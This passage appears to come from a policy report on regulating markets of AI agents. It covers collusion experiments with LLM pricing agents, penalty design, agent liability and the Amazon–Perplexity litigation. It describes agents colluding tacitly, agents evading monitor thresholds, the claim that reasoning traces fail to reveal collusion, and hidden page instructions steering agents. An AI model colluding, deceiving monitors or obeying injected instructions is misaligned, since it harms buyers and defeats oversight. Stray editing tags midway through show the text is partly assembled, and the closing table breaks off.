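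Fixed dates for ordinary reviews make it harder to time a release to influence the rules, because other models may arrive before the regulator recalculates. But someone in Bob's position may lose 0.10 instead of 0.04 while waiting for a review. A temporary cap on new models would limit that loss, and serious harm should trigger an immediate review.

The review itself should compare three cases:

1. the old rules without the new model
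2. the old rules with it
3. the best available rules with it

For each case, the regulator should record what each side receives, the total, and which models people would use, and list every equilibrium separately. Comparing the first two cases shows the effect of the new model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of changing the rules. Bob loses 0.10 from the new model and gains 0.06 from the rule change. If the third case calls for new rules under which nobody uses the new model, the regulator has found a possible Poisoned Apple.

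The regulator should then consider capping or banning the model under the old rules. If people can run the model where the regulator has no control, the regulator can adopt the new rules and charge Alice 0.03, which goes to Bob. Each then gets 0.49, and Alice gains nothing from the release. The regulator should charge only principals who contributed to the release, since others may benefit from a rule change by accident.

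If nobody would gain by switching to the new model under the current rules, the old outcome is still an equilibrium and the regulator should leave the rules alone. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) assumes that people stay with an equilibrium that survives, so the new option changes nothing. That assumption may hold less well for agents whose owners can change models in a minute, so the regulator should keep watching the results.

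The regulator should also leave the rules alone if the improvement from changing them is too small to measure reliably or to justify the cost of adapting. It can test reliability by choosing the best rules on half of the test games and seeing whether they still perform best on the other half. Even when it keeps the rules, it should include the new model in later calculations, because two releases that are harmless separately can together make the current rules unsuitable.

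## Detecting violations, punishing them and settling disputes

A regulator has to find out who breaks its rules and make breaking them unprofitable. Researchers have studied collusion more than any other violation in markets of AI agents, and a small example shows how large a penalty has to be.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition.

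| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| **Colluding** | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

A colluding firm is tempted to cheat because it can earn 20.25 by making 4.5 units while its rival makes 3. But if the rival then goes back to competing, the cheating firm gains 2.25 once and earns 2 less in every later round than it would have by colluding. Firms that expect to keep meeting can therefore collude by watching each other's output, without exchanging messages.

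Colluding brings each firm an extra 2 per round. If a regulator catches and fines it with probability 0.25, the fine must exceed 2 / 0.25 = 8 to remove the gain. Making the firms repay their customers would not be enough, because buyers lose 14 per round, or 7 for each firm, and a one-in-four chance of repaying 7 costs a firm only 1.75 on average, less than the 2 it gains.

The penalty must also grow with the offence. If the firms collude for ten rounds and then face one investigation with the same chance of success, the fine must exceed 80. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines do not change the price a lasting cartel settles on, but damages that accumulate with the overcharge lower it.

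### How readily language models collude

In experiments that Garra summarises, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not send messages. They soon charged more than competing firms would. Prices were highest when the researchers told the agents in the prompt not to undermine profitability, and lower when they told them that a firm usually sells more by undercutting a competitor. When the researchers rewound some runs and inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes, the agent charged more, which suggests that fear of retaliation helps to keep prices up.

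Such collusion is easier to disrupt than these results imply. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pricing game with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
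| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A platform can therefore reduce the risk by admitting more sellers and by not giving every seller its rivals' price history. In its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, the US Department of Justice likewise targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data. In the experiment, however, adding a third seller did not reduce the risk. Differences in model size also hardly mattered, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price.

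Reading the agents' reasoning is a weaker safeguard. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that this method cannot detect collusion among pricing agents. An honest seller, like a colluding one, may write that it wants to avoid a price war, so a regulator has to look at what agents do.

### A public rulebook with automatic penalties

The fullest test of automatic enforcement is in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two firms repeatedly decided how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. By the standard formulas, competing firms would each devote about 64% of their output to the product they make more cheaply. The worry is that they specialize further and leave each product almost entirely to one firm.

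The system that polices them has three parts:

- The governance graph is a public file, fixed before the first decision. It lists the standings a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves a firm from one to another, and how it can recover.
- The Oracle is an ordinary program that gathers evidence from each round's output. It checks whether firms change output together, whether their outputs stay unusually alike, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm concentrates on one product.
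- The Controller applies a penalty if the graph provides for it, and records every step in a log that allows additions but no changes.

Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds, which can reduce the penalty. Each round, both firms receive a notice of their standing and of how to restore it.

The reasoning in the earlier example also applies to these fines. If the firms divided the products completely and each charged the monopoly price, colluding would gain each firm about 20% of its profit. A 35% fine would remove that gain if firms paid it in at least 56% of colluding rounds, and a 100% fine would remove it if they paid in at least 20%.

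Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against itself and against the other two. They ran each of the six combinations 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. The three conditions were no governance, a written prohibition in the prompt on collusion and dividing the market, and the governance graph. The collusion tier, a score from 0 to 4, measures how far specialisation and concentration exceed their competitive levels.

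| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean tier for all six combinations, mostly by correcting firms through sanctions, since the threat of sanctions alone rarely deterred them. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

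These effects are large, but the researchers knew in advance what form of collusion they were targeting. The collusion tier measures concentration and specialisation, which are also two of the Oracle's four signs, so firms that found another way to exploit buyers could escape the fines and still get a good score. The notices also told firms to diversify. No group received the notices without the fines, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from the repeated advice.

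The tier is also a poor indicator of what buyers pay. In the earlier study that this market copies, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Under the paper's demand formula, the price would then be $57.50, compared with about $63 if the firms competed. Dividing the market that way would register as severe collusion on the tier, even though buyers pay less. A platform that adopts the system should add prices to its evidence. It would also need to test the system with more than two firms and with newcomers, since the experiment included neither.

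### Whether a written prohibition can work

Banning collusion in each agent's instructions takes much less work than building an Oracle, but the evidence on whether it helps conflicts. In *Institutional AI*, GPT-5 Mini's mean collusion tier rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when its prompt prohibited collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, the same model's prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production, when it was instructed to avoid collusion.

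Differences between the games probably explain much of this. An agent that sets prices can comply by charging less. In the two-product market, the prohibition listed specialisation as an offence but also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, which favours the product it makes more cheaply. Keppo and colleagues ran only five games per condition, but their result is enough to show that a written ban can work.

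Garra compared a warning with two other remedies, using two sellers that ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with the more collusive of the two GPT-4 prompts. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the sellers scored 0.57 without intervention. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the score to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits lowered it to 0.08, even though the sellers did not know the formula and saw only that high prices earned them less. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed the other two below the competitive price for a three-seller market. Each remedy was tested in seven runs, so their ranking is tentative.

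A platform usually can't read its sellers' prompts, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to put a ban in its agent's prompt. Penalties and competition work without the firm's cooperation, so such a ban is best treated as an easy addition to them.

### Blocking an act or punishing it

Researchers on software agents studied these choices long before language models. In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws", rules that a designer sets in advance to prevent bad outcomes while leaving agents otherwise free. In 2001, Esteva formally described electronic institutions, which define the roles agents can take, the messages they can send and the steps they must follow. Software between the agents applies these rules regardless of how each agent works internally. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built on this work.

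A rule can be upheld by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which punishes them. A ticket barrier regiments the rule that passengers must pay, while a guard who fines people without tickets enforces it. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutions, points out that regimentation requires a barrier that someone can build. Regimentation also leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency.

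A platform should block an act if it controls the act and good exceptions are rare. For example, it can stop a seller from promising one tablet to two buyers by reserving the tablet when the seller accepts an offer. Collusion is harder to block. A platform can delete messages in which hotels agree on a price, but the hotels may reach the same price by watching one another. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a related limit in buildings, where a system can refuse a forbidden command but cannot always prevent the physical condition that the rule forbids.

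Agents can also report each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests borrowing the leniency programmes of competition authorities. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by telling the European Commission about a cartel it belonged to. A platform could grant immunity to the first agent that hands over evidence and reduce the penalties for later ones.

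In 2023, Banerjee proposed a way to break up collusion when the firms have made no agreement that they could confess to. The platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. In an example with two firms, the one that cuts its price loses 2 in each round of retaliation, so a top-up of 2 per round removes its reason not to cut. If both firms believe the promise, collusion collapses at once and the platform pays nothing.

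Agents could abuse rewards of this kind by taking turns colluding and confessing, or by filing false reports against competitors. An agent may also have learned to keep prices high without anything in its records that amounts to a plan, so it would have nothing to confess.

### Innocent suspects, unclear owners and new names

When few sellers collude, even a good detector can accuse mostly innocent ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 groups of sellers collude, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so automatic fines would fall mainly on innocent sellers.

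False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a firm gains less by staying honest if it may be fined anyway. With p as the chance of a fine for a colluding firm, f the chance for an honest one and S the size of the fine, colluding stops paying only when

(p − f) × S > gain from colluding

In the earlier example, with p = 0.25 and f = 0.05, the fine must exceed 10 instead of 8. An honest firm would then expect to lose 0.50 per round despite breaking no rules. A platform should therefore respond to a weak signal with closer monitoring, to a stronger one with an audit, and impose a fine only on solid evidence.

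The auditor has to distinguish collusion from behaviour that only looks like it. Hotels all raise prices during a festival, and agents built on the same model may respond to the festival in the same way. Some coordination is also useful, such as agreeing on a message format or on which agent handles which part of a task. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the agents' communication removed or altered. If prices stay high without the messages, the messages were probably not the cause, although the agents may still be colluding through the prices themselves. The auditor also needs to know what competitive behaviour would look like, which is often unclear in a new market.

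Violations can also be hard to attribute. If two hotels hire the same vendor's pricing agent and their prices rise together, the hotels may not have intended it, and nobody can say which part of the model's training produced the result. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions can then be arbitrary or unfair to the companies that deployed the agents. Recovering the overcharge is easier to justify here than a punitive fine, because it depends on the effect on buyers and takes away only what the hotels should not have earned. But repayment deters firms only if the platform catches offenders often enough. In the earlier example, a firm gains 2 per round and would have to repay 7, so the chance of catching it must exceed 2/7, or about 29%.

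Penalties also have to apply to an agent's owner. In the earlier example, a suspension of five rounds costs a competing firm 80 in lost profit, but it costs almost nothing if the owner can return the next minute with a slightly modified agent under another name. Deposits and identity checks at entry partly prevent this. Idowu and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. A platform can avoid that question by applying fines and suspensions to all of an owner's agents, but this also punishes agents that did nothing wrong.

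Agents may also learn to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their system, where the rules are public. Publishing the rules and penalties is fair to sellers and necessary for deterrence. The platform can still keep the timing of audits unpredictable, so that agents cannot avoid penalties by complying only when they expect an audit.

### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

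Most complaints will concern a single bad transaction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the second phase of an Anthropic experiment, in which Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An AI agent has no money of its own, so someone else must bear such losses.

The law already lets software make contracts. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a paper from the American Arbitration Association, a private arbitration provider, cites the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which provides for contracts between electronic agents even if no person reviewed the agents' actions. A 2024 United Nations model law applies the same principle to cross-border trade.

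This doesn't settle whether a particular purchase binds the principal. Suppose the traveller's agent books two nights at $180 each and she says that she wanted only one. Three legal ideas matter here:

- Actual authority covers what she permitted her agent to do.
- Apparent authority covers what her conduct reasonably led the hotel to believe she had permitted.
- Ratification means that she accepts the booking afterwards, for instance by staying the second night.

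If she authorised up to two nights, she should normally pay. If she set a limit of one night and the hotel could see it, the hotel had no good reason to accept the booking. If the hotel could not see the limit, the case is harder. A court might hold her to the booking and leave her to claim the $180 from the company that provides her agent, subject to that company's terms. If hidden instructions on the hotel's own page led the agent to add a night, the hotel should bear the loss.

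An agent often has several companies behind it. One develops the model, another builds the agent and a third may deploy it. The EU's AI Act divides duties among them, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows about the others' work. They call the resulting fragmentation of responsibility the "many hands" problem. The Act also offers the traveller limited help. Most agents count as AI systems under it, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

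A sensible rule is that the loss falls first on the party that could most easily have prevented the mistake and can check why it happened. For ordinary booking errors, that is usually the agent's provider, which keeps the agent's logs and can ask for confirmation before an unusual purchase. The provider could promise compensation only for purchases outside the user's recorded instructions. If it fully compensated every disappointment, a user could give vague instructions and return whatever she disliked.

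### What the Legal Context Protocol provides

A claim against the hotel also depends on what the parties agreed. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms of a transaction between agents. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and Wayfair.

Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the seller's terms, computes their fingerprint (a short code that changes if a single character changes), and compares it with the one the seller quoted for the transaction. If the two match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, the fingerprint is stored with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the stored one. If a hotel has since changed "free cancellation"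 to "non-refundable", the new text will not match. A party that loses its copy cannot reconstruct the terms from the fingerprint.

The protocol also lets the parties choose which law applies and how they will resolve disputes. They decide what the terms say, and the protocol does not block or delay a sale. The association states that it does not make an agreement enforceable either. In the traveller's case, the protocol could prove what the cancellation terms were, but not that she wanted a second night.

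A draft from before the launch, the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, describes four levels of evidence, each adding to the one before.

| Level | What it adds | What can remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a known web location | Whether the terms have changed since, and whether using the service amounted to consent |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms | Whether the buyer consented |
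| 3 | A signed acceptance | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | Chosen law, dispute process and contacts for redress | Whether a court will uphold those choices |

According to the appendix, no binding authority settles whether an agent's transaction at the first level binds its principal, and consumer law, especially in the EU, can override otherwise valid terms. An agent should therefore read the dispute clause as carefully as the price, because sending a $180 dispute to arbitration in a distant city leaves the traveller with no practical remedy.

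Cheaper procedures are being developed. A draft protocol from October 2025 on the website of the internet standards body IETF (2025) would let agents file disputes electronically and would give each case a verifiable record of who submitted what. For small sums, a platform could refund the buyer as soon as the records support her claim, then recover the money from the party at fault. If that party is a seller, the deposit it paid on entry can cover the refund. Whoever decides the claim, whether a person or an AI system, should give the seller a chance to contest it, since a buyer's agent could easily file false claims.

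## Holding the platform itself to account

A platform that fines cheats, ranks offers and holds deposits can improve a market, but only if its operator chooses to. The operator can also use the same powers to raise its own income, which an agent that serves its user well may reduce.

### How a platform earns its money

A marketplace usually takes a share of each sale. With a 15% fee, it earns $27 from a $180 hotel room and $22.50 from a $150 one, so it gains if a traveller books the more expensive room, even if the cheaper one would suit her just as well. It loses the whole fee if she and the hotel deal directly. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) gives the example of eBay, which prohibits users from swapping contact details and looks for those who try. BazaarBench, the simulated second-hand market, counted moving payment or contact off the platform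 as a safety failure. Doing so is often unsafe because the buyer gives up the platform's protection, but a rule against it also protects the platform's fee.

Amazon's advertising income depends on people looking at its pages. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) puts that income at roughly $56 billion a year, and a later PPC Land article, *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, gives a higher figure in its title. Perplexity, whose shopping agent Amazon wants to keep out, says that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". But models in the ACES shopping experiments often favoured products in the prominent positions that sellers pay for, so Perplexity's claim is only partly true.

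Platforms also profit from data on how people search, compare and buy, which they can use to improve recommendations and target advertisements. If an agent compares options outside the platform, the agent's provider gets most of that data and the platform sees little more than the order.

A small example with invented numbers shows when a platform gains by blocking agents. Suppose 100 shoppers use agents, and each buys goods worth $100. The platform takes a 15% fee. It also earns $5 in advertising on each order that a person places, but none on an agent's order. If it blocks agents, some of these shoppers place their orders on the platform themselves, and the rest buy elsewhere.

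| | Admit agents | Block agents, 80 shoppers return | Block agents, 60 shoppers return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $1,500 | $1,200 | $900 |
| Advertising | $0 | $400 | $300 |
| **Platform's income** | **$1,500** | **$1,600** | **$1,200** |

Blocking pays if more than 75 of the 100 return. With a fee *f* and advertising income *a* per order, the share that returns must exceed *f* / (*f* + *a*). Platforms therefore gain most from a block when they have large advertising income and their customers have nowhere else to order.

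This calculation leaves out the shoppers' losses. If an agent saves its user $8 per order in time and money, a block that brings back 80 shoppers earns the platform $100 but costs those shoppers $640 in total.

### Are large platforms bound to fight agents?

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that the largest platforms have no good alternative to counteracting agents. They define a superplatform as the main gateway to many other companies' services, such as Google for web search or Amazon for shopping. It profits from deciding what people see and from owning the data on what they do. An agent threatens both, and if people go to the agent first, sellers may pay the agent's provider for exposure instead of the platform.

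They reach their conclusion by ruling out milder responses. A platform can build its own agent, but an assistant that only shops on Amazon can't plan a trip with a flight, a hotel and a taxi from three companies. A platform can also restrict its API or charge for it. That stops agents that use the API, but not agents like Muse, which read and click on ordinary pages as a person would.

The remaining risk is that a platform could sabotage agents, either by designing pages that send them round in circles or by adding details that people overlook but that steer agents towards a promoted product. Lin and colleagues predict these tactics rather than recommend them, and cite earlier experiments in which misleading pop-up windows made agents fail much more often.

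Platforms do have a conflict of interest, but "compelled" is too strong. In the example above, a platform that expects only 60 shoppers to return loses money by blocking agents. Walmart and Shopify helped develop the Personal Agent Protocol, so some large sellers and their suppliers evidently expect to gain from admitting agents. Lin and colleagues also point out that Google's share of the search market fell below 90%, but that is a poor measure of how many people have left search for agents, because market share compares search engines with one another.

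According to EMARKETER's *Amazon’s ChatGPT ad buy reveals a bigger strategy*, Amazon blocked two OpenAI programs that fetch web pages, but it also advertises in ChatGPT and has a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, complains that outside agents get prices wrong and don't know a shopper's history, both of which a better connection to Amazon's data could fix.

The block on OpenAI used robots.txt, a public file that lists where automated programs may not go on a site. Nothing forces a program to obey the file. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT shopping tool promises ‘in-depth’ research*, OpenAI told reporters that its shopping tool follows each site's rules, so the tool may show few Amazon products or none. A provider that ignored the file would have a better product to sell, so a voluntary system puts the companies that respect it at a disadvantage.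 This helps to explain why the dispute went to court.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can sign in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies settled on terms, but had later stopped doing so. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop.

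On 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent for purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold before it took effect.

` text if a title requires one, and none does.
</guideline_check>

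<rewritten>
On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Reuters' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* (2026) calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California statute. The judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

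Comet's technical design mattered. According to Perplexity's appeal brief, as PPC Land describes it, Comet runs on the user's computer and sends encrypted snapshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never connect to Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that browses from its provider's own servers.

The judges stressed that their decision was narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Perplexity could still be liable on other grounds, and under a footnote, Amazon remains free to control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out in a comment below McCarthy's article that this shifts the risk to users, since a shopper who counts as the one accessing the site may also be the one breaking its rules.

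Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the judges limited their ruling to the facts in front of them.

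Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, less than two weeks after its launch. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. The block suggests that agents that click through pages are easier to detect than Lin and colleagues assume.

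Amazon says it blocked Muse because the agent doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' passwords, collects account data and bypasses personalised recommendations. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage. Amazon also argues that shopping agents should respect a retailer's decision not to take part, just as a food delivery app must respect a restaurant's. The comparison is fair for a single shop but weaker for a marketplace that hosts many other companies' goods, because Amazon's refusal also decides for sellers who might welcome the orders.

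Platforms can reasonably require agents to identify themselves and handle passwords safely, and any platform that checks agents at entry needs identification. To test whether these are a platform's real reasons for excluding agents, a regulator can ask it to publish its conditions, then check whether it admits agents that meet them and holds its own assistant to the same standard. A complaint that agents skip the platform's recommendations would fail that test, since users want agents partly to skip them.

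### Open interfaces, and who writes them

One remedy is to require large platforms to admit any agent that meets published conditions. A traveller could then change agents without losing access to hotels, and a small hotel could deal with every agent through one connection. The alternative is walled gardens, in which each provider's agents reach only the businesses that have joined that provider's system. The owner of such a system can keep out fraudulent sellers and insure users against mistakes, but walled gardens would recreate the dependence on a few companies that agents could otherwise reduce.

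Openness can also undermine services that people value. If an agent reads a booking site's reviews and then books directly with the hotel, the site earns nothing from reviews it paid to collect and check. If every agent did this, the site would stop collecting them. Travellers would still need somebody to check hotels, settle disputes and offer insurance. Charging separately for these services would let the site survive without forcing every booking through it.

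The access fee therefore matters as much as the right of access. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists how money will change hands as one of the dispute's open questions. In the earlier example, a charge of $5 per agent order would replace the lost advertising revenue, and the platform would earn $2,000 by admitting agents, more than under any block. Users would keep $3 of the $8 that their agents save them. But a charge above $8 would exceed those savings and work as a ban, so a duty to open an interface achieves little without a limit on the fee.

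The right level for that limit is less obvious. A fee that replaces all lost advertising income protects the platform from competition at users' expense. Limiting the fee to the cost of serving agents is easier to defend, but a platform that relied on advertising might then have to charge sellers more.

Payment standards raise the same problem of control, because companies with a stake in the trade write them. OpenAI developed its checkout protocol with Stripe, Google developed its own with Shopify and large retailers, and the card networks run their own schemes. These companies know the most about fraud, so it makes sense for them to do much of the work. But they have little reason to add, for example, a compulsory field showing the commission the agent's provider will receive. Consumer groups would ask for such a field, and they need a vote on the standard to get it.

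### Agents that owe loyalty to the user

Kapoor and colleagues propose changing the agents. They distinguish platform agents, which a platform company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from agent advocates, which act only for the user. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what the agent does and decide what data it collects.

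They expect platform agents to dominate by default. Platform companies already have the users, the training data and billions in AI investments to recover, and they can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. Their agents could then learn far more about people than today's recommendation systems do. People can still bypass a platform, for instance by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host, but someone who leaves every booking to the platform's agent may never see that option.

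To change this course, Kapoor and colleagues propose broad public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards for interoperability and safety, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Public access is the most expensive of these and the market rules depend on regulators, so good design alone is unlikely to produce an advocate that ordinary people can use.

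Somebody also has to pay to run the agent. If a traveller's agent earns its provider a 3% commission on $3,000 of purchases a year, the provider would need a subscription of $7.50 a month to replace that $90. Many people would find that cheap for an agent with no financial stake in their choices, but Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that few can tell whether a free agent is costing them more.

Loyalty also doesn't solve every problem. The two travellers' agents that flooded a hotel with requests, for example, were perfectly loyal. A market made up only of agent advocates would still need someone to charge for flooding and punish collusion.

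### When the agent's provider becomes the gatekeeper

Anyone who proposes to free users from platforms by giving them independent agents has to answer the objection that the agent's provider may take the platform's place. In Lin and colleagues' account, the provider collects offers from many sites, filters and reorders them, and can then charge sellers for exposure. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept the objection, since they count OpenAI and xAI among the companies that aspire to become platforms. Meta's planned fee on Muse's sales is an early example of a provider taking on the platform's role.

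Leaving such a provider may be harder than leaving a website. An agent that has handled someone's purchases for three years has a record of their sizes, their budget and the airlines they avoid, and a new agent starts without it. A right to move that record to another agent would reduce the problem, provided the new agent can read the format.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain the economics behind both the hope and the worry in *The Coasean Singularity*. They disclose that one of them works for Amazon. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets shapes how firms organise themselves. People have to put effort into learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that others keep them, and agents may soon do this work very cheaply. LinkedIn, Airbnb and similar platforms arose largely to reduce the effort of finding a match, so Shahidi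 and colleagues expect agents to spread first in the markets those platforms serve.

Easier search should weaken platforms, because sellers no longer have to be on the one most buyers use. How much of the benefit goes to users depends on whether platforms admit rival agents and how many companies can supply good ones. Training a large model has high fixed costs, so if successful agent providers need their own models, Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to become about as concentrated as the market for models already is.

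Their analysis also suggests that an independent agent is most useful to people with many preferences to explain. A house seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can tell any agent that in a sentence. A buyer cares about dozens of things, from the commute to the school, so her agent has to know her well, and small errors about her wishes add up. Her agent is therefore harder to replace and harder to check, which gives its provider more power over her. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question, since agents can also crowd markets with requests and give sellers reasons to make prices harder to compare.

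### What public law already covers

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules before people had agents that could shop.

| Rule | What it offers | Gap for agent markets |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act (2022) | Designated gatekeepers may not favour their own products in rankings, and must let users pass their data to others | No clear duty on a marketplace to let outside agents buy |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans on seriously harmful manipulation, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | The duty to disclose concerns contact with people, not between agents |
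| EU rules on unfair commercial practices | Traders must disclose payment for a higher place in search results | They protect a consumer who searches, and an agent may do the searching |
| UK digital markets law (2024) | The competition authority can set rules of conduct for companies that it designates | Each designation covers only certain activities |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026) | Advice on limiting agents' powers and keeping people accountable | Voluntary, and not about market power |
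| AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US standards institute NIST (2026) | Support for industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity | Voluntary |

The Digital Markets Act comes closest to covering the dispute over Amazon. The European Commission designated Amazon as a gatekeeper in 2023 for its marketplace and its advertising service. A European shopper can therefore authorise another company to receive the data from her use of the marketplace, continuously and free of charge. Her agent could learn from her past orders, but this right to data doesn't entitle it to place new ones.

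The Act could also apply to agent providers, because it lists virtual assistants among the services it covers. A company normally qualifies only if its service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although the Commission can designate companies with fewer users after an investigation. Muse had a little over 3 million people giving it prompts each week in the autumn of 2026. By the time an agent reaches the threshold, its users may already find it hard to leave.

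A regulator's powers over a platform can depend on which services a designation covers. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. This covered the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The authority could therefore set rules for only the answers, though a shopper may not care which of the two finds her a hotel.

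The rules on paid placement need the smallest change. When a shopper buys through an agent, a seller's label helps her only if the agent passes it on, so the law could require that the label appear in the data the agent reads and that the agent show it to her. None of these rules closes the separate gap in liability when an agent makes a bad purchase.

### Private regulators, and who checks them

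Public regulators often lack the staff and technical skill to inspect a ranking system that changes every week. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed regulatory markets to address this. In these markets, the government sets the results that companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to make sure they do. Each company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. A government might require that platforms never rank a clearly worse offer above a better one in return for payment, and leave private regulators to work out how to test for this.

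The danger is that platforms will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark therefore have the government license the regulators, so that it can withdraw the licence of any that fails to deliver the required results. The government then has to inspect only a few regulators instead of every platform, but it still needs its own expertise.

How the government pays these regulators matters a great deal. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied this using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategy has been earning more instead of calculating the best one. They found that paying regulators only for the violations they catch can undermine regulation, because companies adapt to how hard their regulator looks. They recommend paying regulators by default, except when the government discovers that they missed a violation they should have found.

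An invented example shows why. A thorough inspection costs a regulator 3, and a superficial one costs nothing. Platforms follow the rules only when their regulator inspects thoroughly. The government discovers half the violations that a superficial inspection misses.

| Payment to the regulator | Thorough inspection | Superficial inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each violation caught | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
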